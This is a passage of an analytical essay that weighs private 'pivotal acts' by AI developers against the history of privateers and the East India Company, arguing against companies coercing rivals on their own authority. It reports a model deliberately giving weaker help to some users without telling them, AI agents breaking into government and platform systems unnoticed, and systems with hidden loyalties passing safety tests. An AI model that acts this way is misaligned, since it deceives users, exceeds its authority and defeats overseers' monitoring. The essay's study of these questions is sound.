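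She acknowledges that her scenario also depends on AI research accelerating very quickly. A reader, Linch, commented that governments are much more likely to take over the AI companies, partly or completely, and that this would bring its own problems of concentrated power.

### One attack under three kinds of authority

In an invented example, an American developer called Meridian learns that Oriel, a developer in another country, is training a very powerful system. Meridian believes Oriel won't be able to control it, so it uses its own AI to disable Oriel's data centre. The data centre also runs the timetable for a city's trains, so the trains stop.

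If Meridian acts without asking any government, it is in the position of a pirate. It would reject the label and might repeat Grotius's argument defending the capture of the Santa Catarina, that a private party may enforce the law where there is no effective judge. But only Meridian has checked whether Oriel's system was dangerous. Oriel and the railway can sue if they find out who attacked them. The American government has no commission to revoke, so it can only prosecute Meridian or tolerate what it did. Oriel's government may not believe that Washington was uninvolved.

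Now imagine that the president first signs a commission for this one attack. Meridian becomes a kind of privateer, though a more restricted one, because a privateer could choose among all the enemy's merchant ships. Officials examine the target beforehand, probably relying on Meridian's evidence, and Meridian posts a bond. The United States must answer for the attack, which Oriel's country may treat as an act of war. (The August 2026 programme would not cover this case unless Oriel were a criminal group.)

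Under a standing mandate, Meridian could stop any dangerous training run anywhere in the world without asking for permission again. It would decide which runs were dangerous, hire people to look for them, and negotiate with developers willing to accept inspections to keep their data centres. These powers would make it something like a chartered company. Congress could repeal the mandate, but by then the government might have no inspectors of its own.

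| | No commission | Commission for one attack | Standing mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest precedent | Pirate | Privateer | Chartered company |
| Who checks the target | Meridian | Officials, mainly using Meridian's evidence | Meridian |
| Who pays for a mistake | The victims, unless they identify Meridian and win in court | Meridian, up to its bond and any damages a court awards; the United States bears the diplomatic cost | The victims, unless the mandate provides for claims |
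| Who can recall the power | Nobody granted it; prosecutors can act only afterwards | The president, until the attack begins | Congress, if it can manage without Meridian |

In one respect Meridian has worse incentives than a privateer. A captain who captured a neutral ship had to give it back, so he gained nothing from the mistake. If Oriel's system turns out to have been harmless, Meridian keeps the customers it won while Oriel was rebuilding. If the delay is worth $2 billion to Meridian and a court orders it to pay $500 million in damages, it is still $1.5 billion better off. A law could let courts confiscate that profit, but a judge would first have to work out how much of Meridian's growth came from the attack.

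### The argument from precedent

The history of privateers and chartered companies suggests the following argument:

1. Private interest distorts how a company enforces rules.
2. Agents exceed their instructions when nobody can watch them closely.
3. Once a private body has used a sovereign power, governments find it hard to take back.
4. Governments correct abuses late.
5. People whom the enforcer wrongly injures need a court.
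6. A company should therefore not coerce others on its own authority, even to prevent a disaster.

The first five statements describe the old cases reasonably well. It is less clear whether they apply to an AI developer trying to prevent a catastrophe.

### Safety as a motive

Privateers wanted prizes and the East India Company's shareholders wanted dividends, but a developer carrying out a pivotal act would be trying to save everyone's lives, including those of its own staff. Adam Smith noticed that the Company's officials in Bengal planned to make a fortune and go home, whereas the developer's staff could not escape a disaster that killed everyone.

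A developer that wants to survive has a good reason to stop a dangerous project, but that wish gives it no reason to spare a competitor's harmless one. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether the developer is acting from fear or from self-interest.

Anthropic faced this suspicion in June 2026 when it released Claude Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the model gave deliberately less effective help to people developing advanced AI, without telling them. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, and said it wanted to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, critics suggested that Anthropic might be trying to stop its models from helping competitors. Either motive could have led to this policy, so the policy alone does not show which one Anthropic acted on.

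After an outcry, Anthropic made the limits visible and admitted to "the wrong tradeoff" in an apology quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). This was far from coercion, because Anthropic was restricting its own product and public criticism changed the policy within days. But people could criticise the policy only because Anthropic had published it in a technical document. A company planning a pivotal act would probably keep the act secret until it was over.

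### Monitoring software agents

The East India Company's directors waited ten months for an answer from Bengal, whereas an AI developer can record everything its software does and, in principle, stop it within seconds. Fast communication alone does not ensure control, though, since Jameson kept riding after he received an order to turn back.

Several times in 2026, OpenAI's agents entered other people's computer systems. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) collects news reports of these incidents. In June, an agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. In July, agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Around the middle of the year, agents also accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the SEC, which regulates the stock market. OpenAI did not notice those intrusions, which were found by researchers at Transluce,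 an independent laboratory.

On 9 September Lehane wrote that OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring and its isolation of research systems. Another intrusion followed on 20 September.

Görgen, a critic of the industry, cites a New York Times report that some OpenAI employees had raised the alarm months before the Hugging Face attack, because they thought the company kept too loose a watch on new models while it tested them. The answer they got was that OpenAI needed to test fast to keep to its planned release dates. More careful monitoring might have caught some of the intrusions, so his account does not show that monitoring is impossible.

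But a company rushing to stop a competitor would be under even more pressure. It would also let its agents break into other people's systems, so its monitors would have to distinguish an authorised break-in from one that had gone too far. Yudkowsky would probably agree that this is dangerous, since he regards controlling such a system as the main difficulty.

### Whether one act would be enough

Developers stopped by a pivotal act could start again. *We should think about the pivotal act again* asks what would prevent people from building new GPUs after someone had destroyed the old ones. A defender of the pivotal act would need to answer this question before arguing that the developer would act once and then stop, whereas the East India Company spent a century conquering India.

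To keep its advantage for even ten years, the company might have to monitor chip factories and data centres worldwide, and act again whenever it found a new project. It would then exercise the standing mandate from the Meridian example without a legislature's backing. Yudkowsky's questions to Critch would apply here too, because someone would have to do the monitoring and decide what to do about countries that refused.

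A single act might be enough if the world needed only a short delay, for instance to finish working out how to build AGI safely. Nobody knows how long that would take. The company that acted first would also decide whether the delay had been long enough.

### When waiting may be fatal

Parliament began supervising the East India Company in 1773 but did not end its rule until 1858. Britain survived this delay, although many people in India did not survive the Company's rule. If Yudkowsky is right about AGI, nobody would survive a comparable delay.

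The case for waiting for a treaty depends on the size of the risk. If five other developers are close to building AGI, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 41 per cent. Waiting would then seem reckless. If each has a 1 per cent chance, the combined chance is about 5 per cent, and the case for waiting is much stronger.

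The same arithmetic also counts against private enforcement, because if every company may act on its own judgment, the most alarmed one determines whether an attack happens. If five developers are able to carry out a pivotal act, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that the time has come, the chance that at least one of them attacks the others by mistake is again about 41 per cent.

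Even if someone must act quickly, it need not be a company acting alone. In spring 2026 Just Security wrote that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos Preview widely. But Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts how the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models that June. Three days after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all its customers.

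The government had reportedly learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic argued that this did not justify a recall, and Just Security criticised the government for acting without a settled procedure. Officials also depended on a private company for evidence, because Amazon's researchers had reportedly found the weakness.

A government could not give a foreign developer the same kind of order. It would need diplomacy, sanctions or force, and Yudkowsky might say there was no time for them. But if officials could recall a model within days, they could perhaps decide as quickly whether to commission a single attack. Urgency is a reason for officials to decide quickly, but it does not show that a company should act without their decision.

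### A court after the attack

No court could hear Oriel's case before its training run finished, but one could hear it later, as prize courts did after a capture. If the attack prevented a catastrophe, there would be plenty of time to decide whether Oriel had been dangerous, and to compensate the railway either way.

The victims would first need to know who had harmed them. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned of the Australian intrusion in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. The day before, Lehane had called for a law requiring companies to send prompt written notice when their models break into another organisation's protected systems.

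American courts may provide a remedy in some cases. A legal advocacy organisation has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under California's anti-hacking law. Oriel would find it harder to get a remedy if Meridian had a government commission, because a judge might treat the dispute as a matter between states, as the Court of Chancery did in the Nawab of the Carnatic's case. To prevent this, the commission would have to state in advance that victims could sue.

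### Where the comparison breaks down

Some differences make the old cases too pessimistic a guide. If a privateer let a suspicious ship go, his country might lose a cargo of sugar, but if Yudkowsky is right, letting an unsafe AGI project continue could kill everyone. A company that disables computers also doesn't need to tax or govern anyone. The history shows the usual harms of private force, but it includes no case in which the danger was large enough to justify them.

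The old cases are also too reassuring because the East India Company depended on people who could refuse orders, and its Bengal army eventually rebelled. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. They might hide this loyalty so that the systems still passed safety tests. A company with such a workforce would not have to fear mutiny or informers.

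Britain was also able to take back the East India Company's power, although the Company's army had outgrown Britain's. Parliament never had to fight that army because the Company's directors and shareholders were in London, it needed a loan in 1773, and it could not keep its monopoly without Parliament's consent.

AI companies are currently within governments' reach in much the same way. Their staff and data centres are all in some country's territory, and they depend on specialised chips from a handful of manufacturers. Just Security suggests that governments use this dependence to control the largest training runs. In Cotra's scenario that would stop working, because the police and army would need the company's AI to enforce an order against the company.

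The June order to Anthropic did not test this, because Anthropic complied and the order concerned models that customers outside the company were already using. A government would find it much harder to verify that a company had stopped secretly using a model.

The US government has tried to limit its dependence on AI suppliers. Just Security reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires the national security agencies to make sure that no supplier can disable or weaken the AI systems they rely on. This would help if a company threatened to withdraw its product, but would do less to protect the agencies against a system with hidden loyalties.

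A successful recall might also leave the power as unaccountable as before. When the Crown took India from the Company, Indians gained no vote. A government that took over Meridian's mandate could disable data centres anywhere in the world, including those of its opponents at home. Forethought considers heads of state and military officials as dangerous in this respect as company executives. It advises governments not to centralise AI development in one project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks, and to buy military AI from several suppliers.

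Amodei himself cites the East India Company as an example of a business that took on some characteristics of a state. He worries that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI, and he wants checks on both.

The accord that President Trump and technology executives signed at the White House in September 2026 provides few such checks. Görgen writes that it encourages each company to adopt internal controls and hire an outside auditor, who would report to a committee of the company's board. No public authority receives the reports or can impose a penalty.
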